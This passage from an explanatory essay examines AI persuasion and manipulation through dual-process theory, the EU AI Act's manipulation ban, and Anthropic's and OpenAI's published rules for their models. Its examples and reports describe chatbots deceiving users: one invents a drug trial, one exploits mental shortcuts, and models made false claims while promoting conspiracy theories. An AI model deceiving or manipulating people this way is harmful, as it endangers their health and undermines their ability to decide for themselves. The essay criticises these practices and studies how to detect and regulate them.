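The conspiracy results fit careful thought better, though the subject may explain the difference. Someone whose reasons for believing in a plot have collapsed needs to find new ones before he can believe in it again, while someone who has changed her mind about taxes will keep hearing arguments from both sides. The conspiracy chatbot also received each person's own reasons before it began, which may matter. The 2025 political trials could help check this, because the experiment with the one-month follow-up also gave the model the reasons of some participants in advance. If answering those reasons makes a change last, these participants should have kept more of their change than the others did.

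## Rules against influence that bypasses reasoning

An agent can treat people badly even when it gets them to eat less salt. Critics say that agents aimed at System 1 manipulate people by changing what they do without giving them anything to reason about. For example, a designer may have a chatbot mention an actor's diet to a man with high blood pressure because he won't ask what an actor knows about medicine. He may end up healthier, but he has acted on a reason that he might reject if he examined it.

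Kong (2025), in *Persuasion and Safety in the Era of Generative AI*, uses definitions from earlier research. Rational persuasion influences people through "reason, evidence, and sound argument". Manipulation influences them intentionally and covertly, "by targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities". On this view, manipulation is harmful even when the decision turns out well, because it weakens people's control over how they decide. The definition of manipulation includes intention, concealment and vulnerability, but not the speed of thinking.

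### Four replies to the objection

One reply is that some influence is unavoidable. A canteen has to put something at the front of the counter, and a chatbot has to mention something first. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised nudges, stress this point. It means that influencing people isn't always wrong, but it doesn't justify every kind of influence. For example, a chatbot that describes a drug can open with whatever matters most to the patient or with whatever is most likely to make him buy it.

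Defenders also point out that shortcuts are often sound. Whether a cue deserves trust depends on how much more often it comes with good advice than with bad. Say that heart specialists endorse 90% of good diets and 30% of bad ones. Someone who gives a diet an even chance of being good should become more confident when she hears of their endorsement:

0.9/(0.9 + 0.3) = 75%

An actor who would endorse any diet for a fee gives her no reason to move from 50%. She may take in both endorsements equally quickly, so the problem with the actor's endorsement is that it is uninformative.

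A third reply is that people can opt out, but they can resist an influence only if they notice it. The man can keep salting his food, and a doctor who sees the AI's recommendation first under FASCAI's System 1 nudge can still reject it, but she may not realise that it has already shifted her own estimate. Consent in advance is a better safeguard because the person chooses the method as well as the goal, as when the man asks an app to frighten him out of buying crisps.

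Finally, a good end may justify the means. Lieto relies on this when he limits his use of fallacies to purposes such as health advice. But the persuader decides which ends are good, and may be wrong. The justification is also weaker if an honest method works about as well, as it may when a chatbot can argue from evidence. It is strongest in an emergency, when there is no time to go through the reasons.

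### A true warning and a false argument

The distinction between System 1 and System 2 is a poor guide to which kinds of influence are acceptable. For example, a man is about to take two tablets that are dangerous together when a chatbot fills his screen with a red message telling him to stop because the combination could kill him. He puts them down in fright before he has thought about it.

In the other example, a chatbot that sells herbal supplements tells a man about a trial it has invented, in which patients who swapped their blood pressure tablets for the supplement had fewer strokes. It gives him the numbers in each group, invites him to calculate the difference and asks whether he can see a flaw. He spends ten minutes on this, finds no flaw and stops taking his own tablets.

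A rule against aiming at System 1 would forbid the warning and allow the invented trial. Its defenders could add a second rule against deception, which would forbid the trial, but the first rule would still forbid the warning. They could also make an exception for emergencies, which would allow the warning, but the rule would still forbid a familiar allergen symbol on a food packet, which is also quick, useful and harmless.

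Requiring accuracy isn't enough to prevent influence that bypasses reasoning. If a drug raises the risk of a stroke from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, a chatbot can truthfully warn that it doubles the risk. A patient would probably worry much less if told that the drug causes one extra stroke among every 10,000 people who take it. A persuader can also mislead by choosing which facts to present, as a chatbot limited to accurate arguments did when it promoted conspiracy theories.

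A better test is whether the person would still accept the influence if he knew how it worked and why the persuader had chosen it:

| Message | Thinking it mainly prompts | Would he accept it if he knew? |
|---|---|---|
| Red warning about the tablets | Fast | Yes, since the danger is real |
| Actor who endorses any diet for a fee | Fast | Probably not |
| "Doubles your risk", without the numbers | Fast | Probably not, if he learned how small the risk was |
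| Fair summary of a real trial | Slow | Yes |
| Invented trial | Slow | No |

The test depends on whether users would accept an influence because some influences may keep working on people who know about them. A doctor who has read about anchoring can still shift her estimate towards the first number she sees. The test is hard to apply because designers have to guess what users would accept and have an interest in overestimating it. Explaining the technique to a sample of users and asking whether they accept it would reduce this problem.

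### Kong's case against fast persuasion

Kong argues that persuasion aimed at fast processing is risky now that language models can write messages as persuasive as those of humans. The argument runs as follows:

1. Manipulation exploits mental shortcuts and so threatens people's autonomy.
2. Shortcuts belong to System 1, or to heuristic processing in Chaiken's model.
3. Manipulation therefore depends on fast processing, and rational persuasion on slow processing.
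4. So persuasion that targets fast processing is risky.

Kong presents the third step as an assumption, in a plan for a dissertation that has no data yet. If the invented trial counts as manipulation, it is a counterexample to that assumption. Even if the assumption is right, the conclusion supports caution about fast persuasion but not a ban. Suppose 40 of 100 messages target fast processing and 10 of the 100 are manipulative. Even if all 10 were among the 40, a filter that blocked every fast message would wrongly block 30 that are not manipulative.

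The dissertation would have people label comments from a Reddit debating forum, about 1,000 as rational persuasion and 1,000 as manipulation, and then test whether language models can tell them apart. One proposed improvement is to ask the model first whether readers would process a comment with System 1 or System 2. That would build into the detector the assumption that manipulation works through System 1. It would be more informative to have one group of people label the comments for manipulation and another group judge which system readers would use, then check how often the comments labeled as manipulation are also labeled as System 1.

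The chatbot trials suggest that generative AI also poses a risk when it appeals to people's reasoning, because it can produce false arguments that look like evidence faster than anyone can check them.

### How people judge fast and slow persuasion

Many people share Kong's suspicion of fast persuasion. Khon, Chen and colleagues (2023) report in *Dual Process Intuitions* that consumers consider persuasion more immoral if they believe it works quickly and automatically, because it seems to bypass their choice. This applies even to pleasant techniques such as humour, which people found more manipulative and less credible than information about the product.

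A poster by Khon and colleagues describes three studies. Participants rated how far each tactic or advertisement relied on reason, among other signs of slow processing, and how immoral it was. In the last two studies they also rated how it changed their attitude, from −5 to 5. The table shows how the other ratings changed with each extra point of belief that the persuasion worked through slow processing:

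| Study | What people judged | Immorality | Attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 marketing tactics | −0.41 | Not measured |
| 2 | 25 advertisements | −0.31 | +0.45 |
| 3 | A watch advertisement with a celebrity or with information | −0.25 | +0.49 |

The third study also presented the watch as either a pleasure or something useful, but this did not significantly change the link between perceived processing and immorality.

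The pattern is consistent, but the wording of the questions may explain part of it. The immorality scale included "I feel manipulated when I encounter this tactic/ad", and the processing scale included "This ad relies on reason". Someone who thinks an advertisement gives good reasons will probably disagree with the first and agree with the second, whatever she believes about speed. The watch study has a similar problem, because a celebrity is usually less relevant to a watch's quality than information about the watch. Researchers could separate speed from relevance by comparing a clear energy label, which is quick to read and relevant, with two pages of technical detail unrelated to how well the product works. The poster also doesn't report how many people took part.

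These judgments are about how people *think* an advertisement works, which a persuader can exploit. Khon and colleagues advise marketers to give audiences that tend to resist persuasion "the perception of deliberate choice". The supplement seller's chatbot does this when it invites the man to look for flaws in an invented trial. So a company that relied on complaints to find manipulation would hear more about celebrities than about false statistics.

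Surveys on nudges have found a similar preference for reflection. Janice Jung and Barbara Mellers, in *American attitudes toward nudges* (2016), found that Americans viewed automatic nudges, such as defaults, less favourably than reminders and education, and considered them a greater threat to autonomy. Sunstein's *People Prefer System 2 Nudges (Kind Of)* (2016) also found that majorities often chose the reflective nudge, but many people switched when he asked them to assume the automatic one was much more effective. They seem to treat reflection as one benefit among several, not as a condition every nudge must meet.

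### The European Union's ban

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, prohibits some manipulative systems. The European Commission's original proposal covered only subliminal techniques. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, amendments from the European Parliament led to the addition of manipulative and deceptive techniques.

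The ban applies to companies that sell, supply or use a system, and only if the system meets several conditions together. Here is how two of the chatbots might fare:

| Condition | Invented trial | Actor's diet |
|---|---|---|
| The system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique | Yes, a deceptive one | Arguable |
| Its aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing people's ability to decide in an informed way | Yes | Doubtful |
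| People therefore make a decision they would not otherwise have made | Yes, if the man would have kept taking his tablets | Possibly |
| The decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to | Yes, since he may have a stroke | No |

The ban probably covers the invented trial and clearly doesn't cover the frightening but true warning, so it handles both examples better than a rule about System 1 would. But this is partly because it exempts manipulation that does little damage. It doesn't cover the actor's diet because eating less salt is good for the man, even if the designer was counting on him not to think.

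The third condition is hard to prove for an individual, because nobody knows what that person would have done without the chatbot. The Act also covers groups, which makes statistical evidence useful. If 30 in every 100 users stop taking their tablets after the sales pitch, and 10 in every 100 similar people stop without it, the chatbot accounts for about 20 of the 30 cases. A regulator could show this with a randomised trial, but would have to avoid endangering anyone, perhaps by asking participants what they intend to do and then correcting the false claims.

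The Act is also unclear about whether intention matters, because it refers to "purposefully manipulative" techniques but also to systems whose *effect* is to distort behaviour. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that the ban applies even when nobody intends to manipulate. It could therefore cover a persuasion profile that has come to exploit a customer's weaknesses by accident.

The Commission's guidelines on the ban, issued in February 2025, give images that flash by too quickly to notice as an example of a subliminal technique. They describe manipulative techniques as those that undermine people's autonomy, typically by exploiting cognitive biases or psychological vulnerabilities, and distinguish them from lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims. The man can see the actor's name, so the appeal isn't subliminal even if he never examines it. System 1 therefore covers far more than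 the Act's subliminal techniques.

The law firm Arthur Cox notes that, under the guidelines, a practice must meet all the conditions to be banned. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* points out that the guidelines aren't binding. They link the ban to an older European rule against subliminal advertising in audiovisual media. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) adds that the Act's general exceptions still apply, including the one for national security.

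The EU AI Act's ban on manipulation has applied since 2 February 2025. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus came into force in July 2026 and postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay doesn't affect the ban.

### Company rules for chatbots

AI companies have written rules that also cover manipulation too minor for the European ban. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, and defines manipulation as influencing people through "illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency". Anthropic allows Claude to appeal to emotions "in ways that are accurate and relevant", but not to use techniques that "exploit psychological weaknesses or biases". Claude could therefore give the frightening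 warning about the tablets. The invented trial would count as deception, which Anthropic rules out separately.

Anthropic also addresses framing that nobody can avoid. If someone asks whether they could have saved a pet that died of a preventable illness, Claude shouldn't reply that nothing could have been done. It can point out that hindsight makes things clearer and that the owner's grief shows how much they cared. Claude may choose what to emphasise out of compassion, but not to mislead. Anthropic holds Claude to a stricter standard than it might hold one person, because Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its own views could affect society.

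These honesty rules cover only what Claude asserts as its own view. If a user asks for a persuasive essay, Claude can write one it disagrees with, since both know the essay doesn't express Claude's view. But the user might send it to voters who don't know that. Anthropic leaves such cases to its rules on avoiding harm, which have Claude weigh harms against benefits. The ban on manipulative techniques therefore doesn't automatically protect the voters.

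OpenAI puts more emphasis on leaving decisions to the user. Its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, has had five core values since October 2026, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves".

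According to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a model that privately decides what someone really wants undermines their agency "by substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". The model can instead mention things the person may have overlooked. For example, it might suggest that someone think again before sending an angry email, but it shouldn't treat its guess about what they will later prefer as their decision. This favours prompts that engage System 2, though a model could still steer people by choosing which considerations to raise.

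The previous version of OpenAI's Spec (OpenAI, 2025) prohibited using its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation, and Mowshowitz reports that these prohibitions haven't changed. Newsroom America adds that users and developers can still ask a model to take a particular perspective. A developer could therefore build a chatbot that argues for one side, and it can be hard to tell when such arguing becomes manipulation.

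Models don't always follow the rules written for them. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models against their developers' published rules. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 followed the rules 79% of the time on average but did worse at avoiding political manipulation. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the 2026 Spec, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 also made many false claims when Costello and colleagues had it promote conspiracy theories.

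Companies also have to decide whether to test models for this kind of influence before release. Fortune (2025) reported in April that OpenAI would stop testing new models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people. The company would instead restrict political campaigning and lobbying through its terms of service and monitor how people used the models. Monitoring can catch a customer who runs a forbidden campaign, but it is less likely to catch manipulation by a permitted sales chatbot.
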